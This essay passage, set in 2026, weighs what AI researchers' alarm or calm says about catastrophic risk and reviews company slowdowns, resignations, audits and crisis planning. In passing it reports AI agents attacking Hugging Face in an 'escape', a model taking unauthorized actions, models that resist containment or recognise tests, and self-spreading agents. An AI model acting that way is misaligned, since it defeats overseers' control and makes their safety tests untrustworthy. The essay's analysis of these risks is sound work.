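Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter, announced his resignation on 8 September. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and that he told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that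 he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Coxon made a real sacrifice to act on his stated beliefs. Like Rotblat, he left before any catastrophe. Security officers had forbidden Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas Coxon's announcement soon had more than 115 million views. One researcher's resignation does not slow a company of more than 5,000 people much. It may have more effect on colleagues who had kept similar doubts to themselves, though nobody has measured this.

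The companies had already begun to restrain themselves a little. By 1 September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training or releases and were offering some models to selected partners first. "But neither is stopping," Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. OpenAI had introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a similar system and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). A slower release is not always evidence of a company's restraint, however, since export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that year.

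Amodei went further four days after Coxon's announcement. In an essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
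3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and requested the other two. The first step does not slow anything down, but a slowdown that others can trust would be difficult without it. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

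In early November the evaluators at METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's calls to slow down. Later that month Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. After training any model that advances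 the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve later ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. The delay looks smaller beside the acceleration that METR reported. A company that works twice as fast as last year and loses six weeks out of 52 still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as last year, and Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked Congress for a law that would limit the speed of every company. But Anthropic had said in February that it made no sense to act alone, and by November it was acting alone to some extent, so a company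 evidently has some room to slow down despite the prisoner's dilemma.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that tests had shown these models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

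Mills's two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to show how common these fears are among the roughly 16,000 staff of the two companies. If their accounts are accurate, though, some people who thought that training should stop were still working in November at companies that were training new models. They may have stayed for the reasons that kept physicists at Los Alamos, or because they thought they could do more good inside.

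On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI described a narrower kind of restraint in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research, and argued that slowing it would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

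This closely resembles what the fission physicists did in 1940, when they kept dangerous results secret before anyone had used them and carried on with the work. The companies have a stronger case for continuing in one respect, because people can replace weak cryptography once they know about it, while no similar fix could have made a city safe from an atomic bomb. The companies have brought forward their own replacement to the first half of 2027. But the evidence is secret, so outsiders have to take the companies' word for how serious the weaknesses are.

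### Argument, capability or the July incident

The beliefs in the July letter predated 2026. Arguments about machines that improve themselves were already familiar in 2009, when the AAAI panel rejected them. By 2023 these arguments had persuaded many researchers to give extinction a probability of 5 or 10 per cent, but had changed very little of what those researchers did. People became more willing to act between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, and the two main candidate explanations are the models' new capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face.

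Some of the dates favour capability, including three that Axios sets out:

- 7 April: Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- 4 June: Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and called for a way to coordinate a global pause.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
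- 28 July: employees published the letter.

Anthropic's call came nearly seven weeks before the disclosure, and the letter makes much the same request. The company had also begun moving its product engineers to security in April. So the July incident cannot have prompted either the idea of a coordinated slowdown or the first changes in conduct. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the June call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

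Many signatories said they signed partly because of what they had seen models do. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace had still shocked him. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written his own code a year earlier and now wrote none, because Claude ran the experiments for him. Most of these capabilities appeared in ordinary work, without an accident or a test designed to show danger. Hinton had similarly changed his mind in 2023, after he saw how much the latest models could do and concluded that digital minds might learn better than biological ones.

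Other statements give the incident more weight. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally", and said that it had forced the company to pause training. Amodei said that the attack and the faster progress that came from AI helping to build AI had convinced him to call for a slower pace. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. The six-week delay is harder to classify. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident had caused it, but by his own account the July attack had helped to persuade him that companies should slow down.

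The order of events does not show what caused the letter. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, long enough for the news to attract signatures, but the organisers may have been preparing it for much longer. Similarly, Amodei published his first essay four days after Coxon resigned, but he does not give the resignation as a reason, and an essay with a three-step plan may have taken longer than that to write. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, told Nolan his guess was that many signatories felt a general unease "that a lot of things contribute to".

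Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, even though the attack was OpenAI's failure. This is weak evidence that the incident was not the main cause, since one might expect the people closest to it to have signed most. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, its chief executive was among the signatories, and staff at OpenAI may have felt awkward about signing a week after their company's embarrassment. Schulman gave another reason for signing, which was to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Someone could want that without having learned anything new about the danger. Asking the same researchers the same survey questions at the beginning of July and again in August would have come much closer to separating these explanations.

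## What researchers' calm or alarm says about the risk

Most people cannot judge how dangerous an AI model is, so they look at how worried the experts seem. In September 2026 the experts gave mixed signals. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. Thousands of other researchers said nothing in public and carried on with their work. An outsider who thinks that professions change course only after disasters will also find this silence hard to interpret, because the researchers might have kept quiet however dangerous the work was.

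### Calm as evidence

The argument for giving little weight to researchers' calm runs as follows:

1. Members of a profession usually stay calm about the dangers of their work until it causes a disaster.
2. AI has not yet caused a visible disaster.
3. Most AI researchers would therefore be calm today whether the risk was high or low.
4. If something is about equally likely either way, seeing it happen is weak evidence for either.
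5. So researchers' calm is weak evidence that AI is safe.

The fourth step is ordinary probability, and the second is true unless investigators trace the Minab school strike to AI. The first is doubtful because the argument depends on a claim about what researchers believe, which has much less support than the disaster-first claim about how they act. Bohr and Franck were alarmed before Hiroshima, while most of their colleagues went on building the bomb. Researchers can also act calmly while worried. In the 2023 survey the median researcher gave extinction a 5 per cent chance, and presumably kept working.

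Still, the premise may be true as a rough tendency, and an example with invented numbers shows what would follow. An outsider starts with a 10 per cent probability that the risk is high, and thinks researchers would be calm with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.9 if it were low. After seeing calm, the outsider multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for high risk and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for low risk. The new probability of high risk is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.81), or about 9 per cent.

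| What the outsider observes | Likelihood if the risk is high | Likelihood if the risk is low | New probability that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Alarm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Alarm from companies that gain by it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

These numbers illustrate the logic and do not estimate the risk from AI.

Calm lowers the probability by one percentage point and alarm raises it by eight, both because of the assumption that professions usually stay calm whatever the danger. The more firmly someone believes this, the more alarm should surprise them, and the more it should count as evidence of danger if nothing else explains it. Someone who believed that no profession is ever alarmed before a disaster would have to give alarm a probability of zero, and the letter of July 2026 would prove them wrong. Calm never raises the probability in this example. People who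 treat a profession's complacency as a sign of danger are mistaken, because it only takes away a reason for reassurance.

Alarm among many researchers is stronger evidence if they did not influence one another. If five researchers had each reached their view independently, the same likelihoods would raise the outsider's estimate from 10 per cent to 78 per cent, and 1,134 signatures would raise it almost to 100 per cent. But the signatories of the July letter had read many of the same arguments and often worked in the same buildings. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. The signatories' agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but nobody knows how much stronger.

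In the last row of the table, companies raise the alarm half the time whether the risk is high or low, so their alarm is not evidence either way. A mixed case is more realistic. If a company raises the alarm half the time for its own reasons and otherwise behaves like the researchers in the table, the likelihoods of alarm under high and low risk become 0.6 and 0.55, and the probability of high risk rises to only 10.8 per cent. A cynic could argue that, since tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, a company that really expected a catastrophe might keep quiet. If that makes alarm half as likely under high risk as under low risk, hearing it should lower the probability to about 5 per cent. Karpf observes that nobody can be neutral when reading Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. Readers who trust Amodei see responsible leadership in it, while those who think he is a huckster see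 more salesmanship. Both groups may be reasoning correctly from different likelihoods.

### Reasons to stay calm

Money is the most obvious influence on researchers' judgement. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how a much smaller interest affects honest judgement. Pairs of students read the same evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident, one taking the injured man's side and the other the defendant's, and predicted what a judge would award. They earned a bonus for accuracy. When the students knew their roles before reading the evidence, their predictions differed by about $18,500 on average. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Lying would have cost them the bonus, so most of them had probably persuaded themselves that their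 predictions were right. A researcher who joins an AI company first and studies the dangers later is in much the same position as the students who knew their roles from the start.

The worried employee whom Nielsen met stayed for the house and car, so the salary affected this person's conduct without biasing their belief about the risk. An outsider who judged by conduct would have counted this person among the calm, so people keeping their jobs is poor evidence that they think the work is safe. Nielsen comes closer to describing bias when he says that other worried people's reasons for staying sometimes seem well thought out, but "all-too-often seem self-serving or self-deceiving".

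Shares should have a similar effect to salaries, but one piece of evidence suggests otherwise. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote in September that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if money determined people's beliefs, they should be the calmest. Marks was giving his impression, not survey results. Senior people may be more worried because they know more about unreleased models, or because a company whose founders fear AI promotes people who share that fear.

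Some researchers may hide their concern for fear of ridicule. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), gives a possible example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. In a September interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and in Soares's account Amodei turned to whether Coxon had been criticising Anthropic in particular. However, a chief executive about to sell shares to the public has legal and financial reasons to be careful with words, and Amodei had published a long and worried essay that same month. If Coxon is right, insiders are more alarmed than they sound in public, and outsiders should allow for that.

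Pride probably matters too, but it could make researchers either calmer or more alarmed. They may resist the thought that years of good work could do terrible harm. They may also find it flattering to think that their work is important enough to end the world.

### Reasons to sound alarmed

Worried people often choose to work on safety, so safety teams are a biased sample of the profession. In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 researchers, 100 think the risk is high. Half of those 100 go into safety work, but only 5 per cent of the other 900 do. The safety teams then have 95 members, of whom 50 (53 per cent) think the risk is high, compared with 10 per cent of the whole profession. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, and an outsider should allow for this bias when weighing their views.

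Some people join safety teams because they already worry about AI, but alarm is not limited to those teams. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is responsible for much more than safety, and he wrote in a September essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Counts of company staff also leave out many people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone, because they refuse to help build it. And a person who joined a safety team because of a worry may since have found good evidence for it. Outsiders would learn more by asking what safety researchers have found than by counting how many of them are afraid.

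Prestige is a plausible motive, but there is little evidence for it. Coxon's post drew more attention than almost any research paper does, but he could not have counted on that. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", which makes it less likely that he wanted to damage a rival.

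The commercial motive has better support. VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. A bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in the autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

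AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the related charge that talk of extinction draws policymakers' attention away from proven harms. It notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning. This is good evidence that the warnings influenced politicians, but weaker evidence about why the companies gave them. ChatGPT was released between those dates, which gave everyone a new reason to think about powerful AI. The worry is also older than the companies. The AAAI panel was discussing loss of control in 2009, six years before OpenAI was founded.

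Alarm can also cost a company money. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that the September warning might complicate Anthropic's sale of shares. OpenAI's warnings are hard to explain as simply a bid for regulation if Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, is right that the company tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios reports that OpenAI is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. The company may want rules of its own choosing, which would fit both its warnings and the lobbying that Bores describes.

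Some of the loudest alarm comes from people who would like the AI companies to fail. In November the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, signed another statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Such critics may be wrong, and they have their own reputations to protect, but they would not benefit from a higher share price for Anthropic.

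### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Suppose a man selling carbon monoxide detectors tells a householder that her kitchen is full of gas. His commission is a good reason to discount what he says, but it doesn't affect whether the gas is there. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In the numerical example, learning that a company gains from alarm brings the probability down from 18 per cent towards its starting point of 10, but gives no reason to go lower. Learning that calm researchers own shares brings it up from 9 per cent towards 10. A warning is evidence of safety only if companies facing real danger keep quiet, as the cynic assumes, and the cynic has to argue for that separately.

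Sincere alarm does not prove that the danger is real either. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he is not worried enough to delay selling shares. This is a criticism of Amodei's conduct, and he could still be sincere but mistaken about the danger, or right about it but unwilling to give up much.

Researchers' motives matter most when outsiders can't check their claims. Anyone can look for flaws in the argument that self-improving AI would be hard to control, but only employees can report what an unreleased model has done. VandeHei and Allen admit that the insiders' warnings are vague and impossible to validate, yet think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen such models. That seems like a reasonable argument for investigating, but a much weaker one for adopting whatever policy the insiders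 recommend.

In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a comment for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) similarly argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A government could accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject the remedy its developers prefer.

### If the first disaster is irreversible

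A second argument from the disaster-first claim concerns timing:

1. AI developers will change course only after a disaster.
2. The first AI disaster may be one from which humanity cannot recover.
3. So AI developers may change course too late.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is too strong. Biologists changed course without a disaster, and AI companies changed some of their practices after the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody. It is more plausible that developers will make very large or costly changes only after a disaster. The argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that they may make those changes too late.

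*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a distinction that helps with the second premise. It classifies events in which people lose control of AI by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. If an AI system blacked out a country for a day, the event would be severe but not persistent, and people could learn from it. A persistent event might begin without hurting anybody. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. If that happened, the time to act could run out before the harm was large enough to alarm anyone.

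An article in UnHerd (2026) doubts that even a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, because people have already survived earthquakes, plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. That record is good evidence about natural disasters, since people would almost certainly have died out long ago if such disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of ending the human race each year. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. If they had a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, people would still have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44). There is no record of people surviving AI systems more capable than themselves. Unlike an earthquake, a superintelligent AI might also adapt to what people do to survive it.

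Small disasters may well come first, but they offer less protection than they seem to. If nine out of ten AI disasters are recoverable, and they come in random order, the first has a 10 per cent chance of being irreversible. If a profession needs three disasters before it learns, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of them is irreversible (1 − 0.9³). NASA lost a second shuttle after studying the loss of the first, so one disaster may not be enough. The order probably would not be random, because weaker AI systems come before stronger ones, and this makes an early disaster more likely to be recoverable. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems would apply to strong ones.

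This argument gives someone who is unsure about the risk from AI a good reason not to wait for a disaster to settle the question, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can accept every step and still see little reason for expensive precautions, as the expected-loss rule implies.

### Arrangements that do not depend on a change of heart

Some precautions can work even if most researchers never accept that their work is dangerous. But someone, usually a legislature, still has to adopt and enforce them, so politicians need to foresee the danger instead of researchers.

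When developers agree on a threshold in advance, they promise to stop training or releasing a model found to have a certain dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place. This lets people decide what to do before a particular product and its profits are at stake. A threshold requires a test that reliably detects the ability, but Coxon told Mills that models now routinely recognize when somebody is testing them. It also requires someone who can hold the developer to the promise. Anthropic dropped one of its promises in February when it feared that competitors would pull ahead.

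A shared threshold would remove that excuse but is much harder to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America cannot pause because China will not. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Until somebody finds a way to verify a slowdown without such access, an international threshold would rest largely on trust.

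Outside auditors need access, technical skill and independence from the company they audit. Amodei compares the evaluators he proposes to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and large fines back them up. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen was earning more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

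Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR is too small and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR did publish its awkward finding that Anthropic had sped up, so it has some independence in practice. But companies can still easily refuse voluntary access. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic declined to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. Public auditors also have far less money than the major laboratories. Britain first gave that institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than those laboratories spend in a week. An audit law would need to provide money and the power to stop a release, as the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant gave force to INPO's inspections.

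Protecting employees who speak up is much easier, because it depends on a change of heart in only one member of the profession. Ordinary whistleblowing laws mostly protect people who report a crime, but building a dangerous AI model may break no law. A 2025 California law went further and forbade large AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. Such a law can keep a person from being sacked, but it does little for someone in Coxon's position. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. A general fear like this is harder to investigate than a hidden test result. Employees also need to report to someone who must respond, or their warnings may go unheeded, as Bert Dunn's did before the Three Mile Island accident.

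Crisis planners accept that large changes may have to wait for a disaster, and try to make good use of it. Besides drafting treaties early, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on "red lines", meaning uses or abilities of AI that governments would not tolerate. They also want governments to define the conditions that would trigger emergency powers, have technical means of shutting models down, and set up private channels between rival states. They argue that past crises have often produced rules, but not reliably good ones, and that officials who start drafting in the middle of a crisis are likely to do it badly.

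A plan can fail because the crisis is different from the kind it was written for, or because a new government ignores it. The US National Security Council had a 69-page plan for pandemics by 2016, but the White House did not follow it in early 2020. A plan for AI would also need officials to identify the cause quickly, and after the attack on Hugging Face even OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. A plan that starts only after a disaster is useless if the first disaster is irreversible. Governments could reduce that problem by letting near misses, such as another escape like the one in July, trigger the plan before anybody had died.
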